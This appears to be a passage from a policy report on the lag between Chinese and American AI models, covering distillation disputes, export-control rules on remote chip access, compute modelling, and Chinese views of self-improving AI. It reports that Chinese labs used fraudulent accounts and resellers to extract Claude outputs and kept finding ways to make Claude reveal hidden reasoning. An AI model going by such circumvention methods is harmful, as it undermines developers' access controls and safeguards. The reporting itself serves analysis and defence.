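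| Method | Earlier lag | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, daily average | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May) |
| Raschka, Chinese models at release | 130 days (January 2025) | 95 days (July), 64 days (November) |
| UK AISI, open models on cyber tasks | 6–10 months (start of 2025) | 4–7 months (July) |

CAISI has no comparable earlier figure, but its estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June. These results suggest that the lag has held steady or shrunk a little. Its length is still uncertain, with estimates from two to eight months for public models, but no method shows it growing by more than about a month.

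That is evidence against the simplest version of the compounding argument, in which only the leader speeds up. If the American pace had doubled while the Chinese pace stayed the same, the lag would have grown by about three months within a year. Either the Chinese companies also sped up, perhaps partly by training on American models' outputs, or the frontier as a whole accelerated less than Anthropic did, and too little to lengthen these lags noticeably.

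The gap in capability, however, appears to have widened in late 2026. New American models added six points to the Artificial Analysis gap, and 31 points separated K3.1 Pro from Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index. Cloutier and colleagues would expect such a gap to close again. They describe a cycle in which a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and catch up. In each of the three eras they identify, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. But three eras are a small sample, and the first closed model of an era is easier to match than the current frontier.

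祁瑞峰, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, asks whether the latest American gains come from an ordinary release cycle or from AI that has begun to improve itself, and finds too little evidence to show a lasting difference in research speed. The next Chinese releases should help answer the question. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 368. If a Chinese model reaches that score by February 2027, the lag will have stayed at about three months even though the frontier is moving faster. If none has by August, the lag will be at least nine months, twice as long as R1's was at release.

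## The dispute over distillation and withheld models

If a Chinese company matches Fable 5.2 within a few months, it may be partly because it could use Fable 5.2 or other recent American models. Parker Whitfill, who with Wu studied whether a compute shortage would hold back automated research, raises this possibility as an objection to the compounding argument. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A rival with access to GPT-8 can use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. In Whitfill's example, the follower ends up ahead after spending far less on research. OpenAI might forbid customers from using GPT-8 to build competing models, but Whitfill asks how it could enforce the ban, legally or technically.

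The saving is real, but OpenAI can use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 too, and it can start earlier. If the follower starts on the day GPT-8 goes on sale, then

calendar lag = time the leader keeps the model to itself + extra time the follower needs to build the next one

The follower needs extra time if it has fewer chips or doesn't know the leader's methods. In the table, the leader withholds each model for three months, and the follower takes 50% longer than the leader to build the next one.

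| Time the leader needs per generation | Follower's lag | Lag in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 3.5 months | 3.5 |

When research speeds up, a shortage of chips delays the follower less, but the three months stay the same and span more model generations. A follower without access to the leaders' models has to build each generation with its own previous model, and falls another half a generation behind each time. Whitfill's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the lag in time would keep growing while leaders sell recent models. It is a weaker reason to expect the follower to overtake them, and the capability gap can still widen.

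### The cost of keeping models back

The obvious reply to Whitfill is that OpenAI does not have to sell GPT-8. It could keep GPT-8 for its own research and sell an older model, a model that does only one kind of work, or finished products that GPT-8 made. It could also sell GPT-8 but limit how much each customer uses.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The main reason seems to have been the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, not fear of copying, but the restriction probably made copying harder as well. The public could buy a similar model, Fable 5, two months later. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), seven Chinese laboratories had tried to distil Claude since February. All of them targeted models on general sale. Anthropic saw no attempts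 on Mythos Preview or the later Mythos 5, though it may have missed some. One case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, presumably Fable, so the protection gained by withholding Mythos Preview did not last long after public sales of Fable began.

A company that withholds a model to protect it loses revenue. Anthropic took in about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If withholding its newest model for three months cut its sales by a fifth, it would lose about $1.6 billion that it could have spent on chips. Customers can also switch to other companies' models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that by early September, Chinese models had drawn more use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, which tracks use of many companies' models.

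A withheld model also gets less feedback, because fewer people find its faults or show the company what they need. Trusted partners can provide some of that feedback. Anthropic reports that the Firefox team, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, raises the separate concern that a growing gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power in one company, or give it a large advantage in areas such as hacking and persuasion.

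A company loses less revenue by selling a weaker model than by selling nothing, but in both cases followers can distill a competitor's model instead. If Anthropic withheld its best model while OpenAI sold an equally good one, Chinese companies would learn from OpenAI's model, and Anthropic would have lost customers for little gain.

A government can make every company hold back at once. In June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by taking both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Although the order covered only one company's models, it interrupted sales of two of the best models in the world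 for more than two weeks.

### How distillation works

A follower can rent an American model to do research, as in Whitfill's example, or it can train its own model on the American model's answers, which is called distillation.

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as fixing faults in software, and writes thousands of tasks that require it.
2. A strong "teacher" model attempts the tasks, and the developer saves its answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
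3. The developer throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code or asking another model to grade the work.
4. The "student" model trains on what remains. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answer, one fragment of text at a time.

If the teacher's answer consists of the fragments w₁, w₂ and so on, the last step lowers

−Σ log p(wᵢ | task, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

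where p is the probability that the student gives to each fragment. This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, with the teacher's answers in place of ordinary text.

The number of examples can be small. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family. So few examples can help because the student model has already learned language and facts in pretraining, and the teacher's answers show it how to use them.

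The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by inventing practice tasks or grading the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Those grades could serve as the rewards for such training. A student trained this way is not limited to imitating the teacher's answers, and it might surpass the teacher on tasks with clear criteria.

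Distillation works best for skills that a developer can cover with many examples and check easily, but it doesn't reproduce everything a leading model can do. The student's developer also doesn't learn which algorithms, data and experiments produced the teacher, so it may have to wait for the next American model before it can advance again. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

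Distillation has a mixed effect on the demand for chips, because it saves the student model's developer much of the work of producing good examples but not the work of training on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The American company's chips produce the answer, and the Chinese company can train on it as often as it likes. Anthropic stresses that large-scale distillation still needs advanced chips, and treats this as another reason for export controls.

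### Accusations and denials

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the activity concerned programming, tool use and other agent tasks. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

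A larger campaign soon followed. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The company warned that such campaigns would help Chinese companies match Mythos Preview's cyberattack abilities sooner.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. Defense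 One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government likely knew.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. The commerce ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

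Much of this defence is about whether distillation is legitimate, not whether it took place. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors, and Anthropic objects in particular to false identities and stolen login details. Anthropic's own conduct weakens its moral position. It paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

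The evidence for the campaigns is fairly detailed, but almost all of it comes from the accusers. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The agencies' advisory lists the American models each company targeted and explains how they disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chen and Li, writing in the state-backed Global Times, object that the agencies published no evidence for their claims.

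### Whether American companies can block it

The Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic had described its new defences, which suggests that they were not yet enough. The campaign's 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, averaged about 26 per account per day. An ordinary customer might send that many, so a daily cap would either let the campaign through or annoy paying customers. Companies can instead look for similar requests from many accounts, as Anthropic does. But when Anthropic bans an account, the resellers that give Chinese companies access to Claude open another. Anthropic also says that some resellers save other customers' conversations with American models and sell them, so a developer can get training data without sending any requests itself.

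Another defence against distillation is to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning, partly for this purpose, and Anthropic has its own measures. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories keep finding new ways to make Claude write out its reasoning.

Followers can also start distilling a new model almost as soon as it is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Followers still have to train their own models on the outputs.

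Limits on access should work better against a follower that wants to rent automated researchers than against one that distills. A distiller can reuse each answer, but a company that uses American agents in place of its own researchers has to keep paying for them every day, and its larger volume of use is easier to notice. If OpenAI or Anthropic had too few chips to serve everyone, it could also give its own researchers priority.

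Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects distillation to become easier to detect. He argued in an April memo that abilities built on it may therefore not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### How much of the catch-up it explains

In November 2026, Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. A US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official was describing talks in Chengdu in July, where Chinese regulators defended distillation as standard and offered to act against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

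The scale and targets of the campaigns suggest that the companies find American outputs valuable. Kimi K3, for example, was strong in agent work and short coding tasks, which Moonshot's campaign had allegedly targeted, and weaker in hard mathematics and long cyberattacks. But Moonshot could have produced the same pattern by concentrating its own reinforcement learning on agent work and short coding tasks.

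The volumes fit the official's account less well. MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February and DeepSeek for under 1 per cent, but DeepSeek's models have generally attracted more notice. DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. ByteDance, which made the best Chinese model on one ranking in March, is not among the six companies in the advisory. Billions of tokens are also a small amount beside the trillions used to pretrain leading models, so distillation can explain much of the later training but little of the pretraining.

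Both sides could be right, because the causes depend on each other. Answers from American models might be of little use to a company without a strong model of its own, and a strong model built without those answers might be a year behind. In that case, removing either one would undo most of the catch-up, so either could be called the main reason.

The main question for the size of the American lead is how long China's lag would become if distillation stopped. In Gan's model, halving all learning from the leader raises the lag after 18 months of takeoff from about five months to eight, but distillation is only one part of that learning. 祁 notes that the Chinese companies have not confirmed the details of Anthropic's account, and concludes that nobody can yet say exactly how much distillation contributed to their models.

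### Papers, open models, hiring and theft

Chinese laboratories can also learn from published papers, but a paper describes a method and leaves the reader to make it work. Open-weight models are more directly useful, though American ones give China little access to the frontier, since Amazon's Ergo was almost six months behind when it came out. Much of the borrowing goes the other way. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off access to these models. 祁 adds that American companies have absorbed Chinese ideas for making models cheaper to run. This borrowing helps the United States, but Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private as well.

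New employees bring know-how that isn't in any paper, and some also bring trade secrets. Axios reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

Theft of a model's weights would be the most complete transfer. A follower with the weights has the whole model, including abilities that its developer never sold, and can run it without limits or monitoring. IFP recommends that the American government develop common security guidelines against such theft and test them in its own facility.

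A country that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Suppose a country steals the leader's best automated researcher, has one eleventh of the leader's compute, and learns nothing more from the leader. If research is fully automated and its pace is proportional to compute, the follower makes about half a month's worth of the leader's progress in the next six months. By then its lag has grown from zero, just after the theft, to about five and a half months. In Forethought's model, where pace depends less on compute, the lag is about four and a half months. A single theft could still be disastrous for the leader if the model is good enough to cause great harm or to decide a conflict. But to stay close, a follower with much less compute needs repeated thefts or continuing access.

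### Whether self-improvement makes copying harder

Automated research could make a company's methods easier to keep secret. If AI agents discover the methods, more of the knowledge may exist only in the company's code and experiment records, and departing staff may take less of it with them. The company may also never sell the model that matters most for the next round of research. Until now, Chinese companies have been able to learn more from American models as those models improved, by training on their outputs. 祁 fears that fewer abilities will spread this way while the feedback inside American companies grows stronger. If so, more than the quarter of a speed-up that Sytsma assumes could survive copying.

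On the other hand, a model that can do research contains much of the skill a follower lacks. The follower also has an easier research problem, because it knows the leader's result is possible and, if the model is on sale, can compare its own attempts with it. In the 2026 tests, agents did much better at reaching a defined goal than at finding a new idea. Agents may therefore speed up copying a method more than inventing one, and the follower might not need the leader's newest model to do the copying.

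It matters a good deal whether distillation can transfer research ability. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run efficiently, so followers can apparently gain some of this ability, either through distillation or by developing it themselves. Judgement about which experiments to run should be harder to transfer. Checking a piece of code takes seconds, whereas finding out whether a research decision was good can take weeks and many chips, so a developer would struggle to collect thousands of examples and discard the bad ones. If so, followers will get good automated engineers from the leaders well before good automated scientists.

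A follower that rents or steals a model also gains less from it the longer the leader has had it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public could buy Fable 5, and the faster research runs, the more progress a leader makes during such a delay.

Fast progress could also reduce the sales a company loses through such delays. A company that finished a new generation of models every month could sell one that was three months old and still offer customers something much better than they had a few months earlier. It would lose few customers as long as no competitor sold anything newer. A single American company far ahead of the rest could therefore hold back its best models. If two or three American companies were close together, each would be tempted to sell sooner, and Chinese developers could learn from whichever model came out first.

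## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A Chinese company that copies an American method still needs chips to train a model with it. US controls have kept Chinese companies from freely buying the best American chips since 2022, so some of them rent those chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for much of this business. If a shortage of compute holds followers back, Chinese models should start to arrive later, or improve by less, once the rule reduces access to chips.

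### What the rule requires

US export law covers sales and shipments of chips, but until November 2026 it did not cover customers who used them over the internet. A data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company without any chip entering China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on such chips in South-East Asia.

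The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, closed this gap by regulating the supply of the chips. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Officials decide each application on its merits rather than refusing them all. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, although the same chips can train language models.

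"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so 12 million units is about 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

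Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. A Chinese company could stay under it by renting smaller amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites. This would hinder a large training run, whose chips must exchange data constantly, more than it would hinder small experiments or AI agents working separately. The rule may therefore restrict the training of big models more than the research behind them.

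The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

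### From the 2022 controls to the defence bill

The new rule follows four years in which Washington tightened and loosened its controls. In October 2022 the bureau restricted exports of certain advanced chips and of equipment for making them, according to a government notice on FR Tracker. A year later it added more kinds of equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From November 2023 it also required a licence to sell advanced chips to any Chinese-headquartered company, wherever the buyer was. This requirement covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but not foreign companies that rented chips to Chinese customers.

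In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which created doubt about the older requirements. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have taken advantage of this doubt to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. The bureau responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The November rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule.

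In January 2026, the government made some direct sales easier. Officials had normally refused licences to export advanced chips to China, but since then they have considered applications case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access.

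A Chinese company can apply to import H200s while the foreign company that rents it similar chips applies to keep doing so. How much compute China loses depends on how many licences of each kind the bureau grants. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the administration has approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. If those chips arrive, they could replace some of the rented ones.

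Congress may limit such sales by law. In July, Senator Jim Banks added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last needed to add three of them to the final defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders had not yet released the package on 4 December.

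The Banks bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It takes a little over two H200s, which are from the previous generation, to match the arithmetic speed of one Blackwell B200. A ban on Blackwell alone would therefore make Chinese computing more expensive and use more electricity, which China has in abundance, but it would not firmly limit China's total computing power.

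### What Chinese companies expect

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with two Chinese developers, and their accounts are the most direct evidence about the rule's effect. Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

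The effect on the lag would depend on how good the delayed models are. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the American frontier when Moonshot published its weights. If each later model is also three months behind on release and a new one comes out every six months, the lag reaches nine months just before the next release and averages six. If a new one comes out every year, the lag reaches 15 months and averages nine.

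In a worse case for Moonshot, each model takes twice as long but brings no more progress than before. Moonshot would then cover six months of American progress each year. Its lag on release would rise from three months to nine after one year and to 15 after two, and a 15-month lag is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants to lock in. The actual result would probably lie between these cases, since a company that releases a model later can use newer algorithms and learn from newer American models. Another Chinese company with more chips could also replace Moonshot as the best follower.

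Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November and missed the date, but chips are not yet the main reason for its delays. One source attributes the missed date partly to better American defences against distillation, and says the new rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. American companies tightened access to their models at about the same time as the rule, so comparing Chinese releases before and after it will not easily separate the effects of the two.

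These forecasts come from people whose interests are unknown, and a Chinese company might exaggerate its difficulties to argue for looser controls or more state support. But the forecasts are consistent with earlier statements by Chinese executives. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the impact of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, though prices can fall for other reasons. If American companies rent the chips that Chinese companies give up, the rule widens the gap by adding to American compute as well as reducing China's. Suppose America has 50 units of compute and China has ten, three of them rented abroad.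 Moving those three units to American customers raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 5 to about 7.6.

### How large the shortage could become

If Chinese companies could neither import nor rent American chips, they would depend mainly on Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Its estimate that America would have an elevenfold advantage under tighter controls comes from a separate study. Anthropic does not say in its text who made either estimate.

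The two estimates measure different things. The figures of 4 and 2 per cent, equivalent to ratios of 25 and 50 to one, compare one year's production at two companies. A country's total compute also includes imports, chips made in earlier years and chips from other manufacturers. Some of Nvidia's output goes to neither country, and the comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make. The ratio of 11 to one covers the whole AI sector but assumes stricter controls, so it can't be used as the ratio for 2026.

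Huawei's share can fall even if its output does not. If Nvidia doubled its output in 2027 and Huawei's stayed the same, Huawei's share would fall from 4 to 2 per cent. The figures also come from roadmaps, which are plans, and they count only arithmetic speed. A chip with too little memory, or slow connections to other chips, can do much less useful work than its speed suggests.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and Anthropic writes that China cannot make it at scale. China also lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. The November rule further restricts having chips made abroad instead of in China, by leaving some foreign chip designers fewer ways to show a factory that their product is not a restricted AI chip.

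### A follower with a tenth of the chips

Automated research makes such a shortage more harmful. AI researchers run on chips too, so fewer chips mean fewer ideas as well as fewer experiments.

Suppose the follower has models as good as the leader's but only a tenth of the chips. If the leader can run a million AI researchers and 10,000 experiments a month, the follower can run 100,000 researchers and 1,000 experiments. How far the follower falls behind depends on how much the leader gains from the extra researchers and experiments.

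With full returns, ten times as many researchers and experiments produce ten times as much progress. With weak returns, many of the extra researchers repeat each other's work or test less promising ideas, and the leader's tenfold advantage only doubles its pace. Both cases fit the formula

pace ∝ (research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45)^λ,

which uses Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute. Full returns correspond to λ = 1 and weak returns to λ = 0.3. Both sides' stocks of chips stay fixed.

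| | Full returns | Weak returns |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's pace if both sides have equally many human researchers | 35% of the leader's | 73% of the leader's |
| Follower's pace with automated researchers | 10% | 50% |
| Calendar lag after a year of automated research, without copying | 10.8 months | 6 months |
| Catch-up time if the leader then stops, without copying | 9 years | 1 year |
| Calendar lag after a year, with copying at Gan's rate | 6.1 months | 3.4 months |

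Automation slows the follower relative to the leader in both columns. Without copying, the lag after a year is less than twice as long with full returns as with weak ones, but the catch-up time is nine times as long. A follower that moves at a tenth of the leader's pace needs ten years to match one year of the leader's progress, even if it starts with equally good models. These results hold whether research speeds up or slows down, because the follower repeats the leader's path at a fixed fraction of its speed.

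Forethought's value for λ, 0.6, falls between the two columns and puts the follower at a quarter of the leader's pace.

Copying considerably reduces the follower's lag. If the leader's pace is steady and the follower absorbs 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month, as the last row assumes, the lag would never exceed about eight and a half months with full returns or about five with weak ones. But this calculation, like Gan's model, treats copying as needing no chips, so the true lag would probably be longer.

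Chip controls therefore lengthen the lead most when extra experiments are valuable and copying is difficult. If extra experiments add little, or if the follower can easily reproduce the leader's findings, the follower may be only months behind even with a tenfold shortage of chips.

### Smuggling and substitutes

Chinese companies can respond to the rule in several ways, most obviously by smuggling chips. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If each chip accounted for $50,000 of that sum, the servers held about 50,000 chips, as many as DeepSeek reportedly owned in January 2025. According to the same paper, American officials also say that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

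The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on what suppliers know about their customers. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. An exporter that sold chips to such a data centre might know only about the intermediary, which is why the rule covers indirect access. Investigators have also become more active. Nash reports a federal investigation into rerouted chips and new Commerce Department restrictions on seven Asian companies. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many chips still get through.

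A company can also do more with the chips it has. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that reduced the computing needed by a factor of three, two such improvements would nearly make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, provided American companies did not also adopt them. Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of compute and cannot replace it. When both sides use the same improvement, the one with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute. So an efficiency gain narrows the gap in effective compute only while the follower keeps it secret, and Z.ai and Moonshot publish many of their models. But even a shared improvement lets the follower reach a given level of ability, such as a dangerous skill in cyberattacks, with less compute.

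China could also put most of its chips into a single project. Suppose America has 100 units of compute and China has ten. If four American companies split the 100 units equally and each uses half its share to serve customers, each has 12.5 units left for research. If China gathered its ten units in one project and used 80 per cent of them for research, that project would have eight. Each American company would then have only about 1.6 times as much research compute as the Chinese project, even though America has ten times as much compute overall.

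To concentrate its chips, however, China would have to take them from companies that use them for their own models and customers, and it would lose the revenue and the variety of approaches that come from competition. The four American companies also learn from one another, so together they would find more than any one of them could alone. The American government could pool chips as well, which would restore the full tenfold advantage.

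The rule could help Huawei by sending it customers who previously rented Nvidia chips. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, the extra demand may have little effect until new factories open, though higher prices could pay for some of them. The Chinese cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the related concern that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

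### When a shortage would show

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". But they already own the chips, so the threat is weaker for those that do not expect to need more American ones. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's claims about whether some earlier rental arrangements were legal are contestable, which gives operators another reason to be cautious.

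Even a strictly enforced rule would take time to change the balance of compute. Chinese companies keep the chips they own, and a model released in early 2027 may have finished most of its training before the deadline. Suppose America has five times as much compute as China and doubles its supply every year, while China's stays fixed. America would have ten times as much after one year and 20 times as much after two. If AI takes over most research in 2027, controls that began in November 2026 will have had little time to widen the gap. They would become more effective each year after that, until Chinese factories begin to make up for the missing imports.

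The controls since 2022 are a poor guide to what a real shortage would do. Chinese models stayed within months of American ones, but their developers could rent chips abroad and sometimes bought them illegally. The November rule will be a better test if the bureau refuses most licences, smuggling does not make up the difference, and Chinese developers lose a large part of their compute. In that case, models that Chinese companies begin training after February 2027 should show the effect, and the first of them will probably appear in the second half of that year.

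## How Chinese companies, researchers and officials see self-improving AI

A Chinese company with too few chips has to divide them among serving customers, training its next model and automating its own research. The split depends partly on whether its leaders believe automated research will widen the American lead. People in China discussed recursive self-improvement a good deal in 2026, but with different concerns. Company leaders mostly describe it as the next stage of the technology, scholars treat it as a research problem, and officials see it as a danger to human control.

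### Ambitions at Chinese companies

In March 2026 Luo Fuli, the lead developer of Xiaomi's MiMo model, spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event. Luo predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and said developers could already see a practical path to it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that major policymakers and investors were in the room. Chow gives the compounding argument as the usual reason for interest in self-improving AI.

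Other companies have set similar goals. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese opinion posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a September 2025 speech that general AI was only a starting point, and that the final goal was a self-improving superintelligence that surpasses people in every respect.

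Wu's speech goes further than most. Chinese companies strike jacquesthibs as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people at most intellectual work but do not plan for AI far beyond human ability. If so, they accept the first half of the compounding argument and have not thought much about the second. A company could still want a model that trains itself just to save money.

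These are statements of intent. Outsiders have no study of a Chinese company comparable to METR's study of Anthropic, so they can't tell whether Zhipu or Xiaomi has sped up by 10% or 50%.

### Liang Wenfeng's staircase

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the fullest account of self-improving AI by a Chinese AI executive when he spoke to investors for almost four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's institutional investors confirmed the transcript was genuine. Huxiu, which published the full text, cautions that some of the numbers could be wrong because software transcribed the recording and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript.

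Liang described AI progress as a staircase. The step in 2025 was chain of thought, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, and the step in 2026 was agents. He said the next is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. After that he expects a "singularity", when a model can do everything people can do, including research on its own next version, and then useful robots as the last step. An investor asked when continual learning would arrive, but Liang gave no date in his recorded answer.

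In Liang's view, self-improvement has to wait for a breakthrough that nobody has made yet. American companies instead expect to reach it by having ordinary coding agents take over more and more of the research. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence that self-improvement can begin without continual learning. But Liang could still be right about the later, faster stages, and today's agents have trouble with the judgement that researchers build up through experience.

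Liang said that every difference between Chinese and American AI, in talent, models or applications, results from computing power. He estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each fragment of text and the largest Chinese ones only tens of billions. To train a model of American size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research. According to Huxiu's summary, the company has the equivalent of about 20,000 older Hopper chips. Since a GB300 has at least twice the computing power of a Hopper, the model would take at least five times DeepSeek's computing power.

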